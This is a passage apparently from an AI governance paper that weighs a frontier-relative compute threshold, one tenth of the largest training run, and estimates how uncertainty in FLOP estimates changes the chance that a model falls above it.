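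Erben and colleagues also discuss a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one tenth of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning find that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But the threshold would itself be an estimate. With Grok 4 as the largest run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth. If the estimates for a model and for the largest run each have a 95% range of a factor of 2 either way, and their errors are independent, a model estimated at 80% of the threshold has a 33% chance of being above it, compared with 26% for a fixed threshold.
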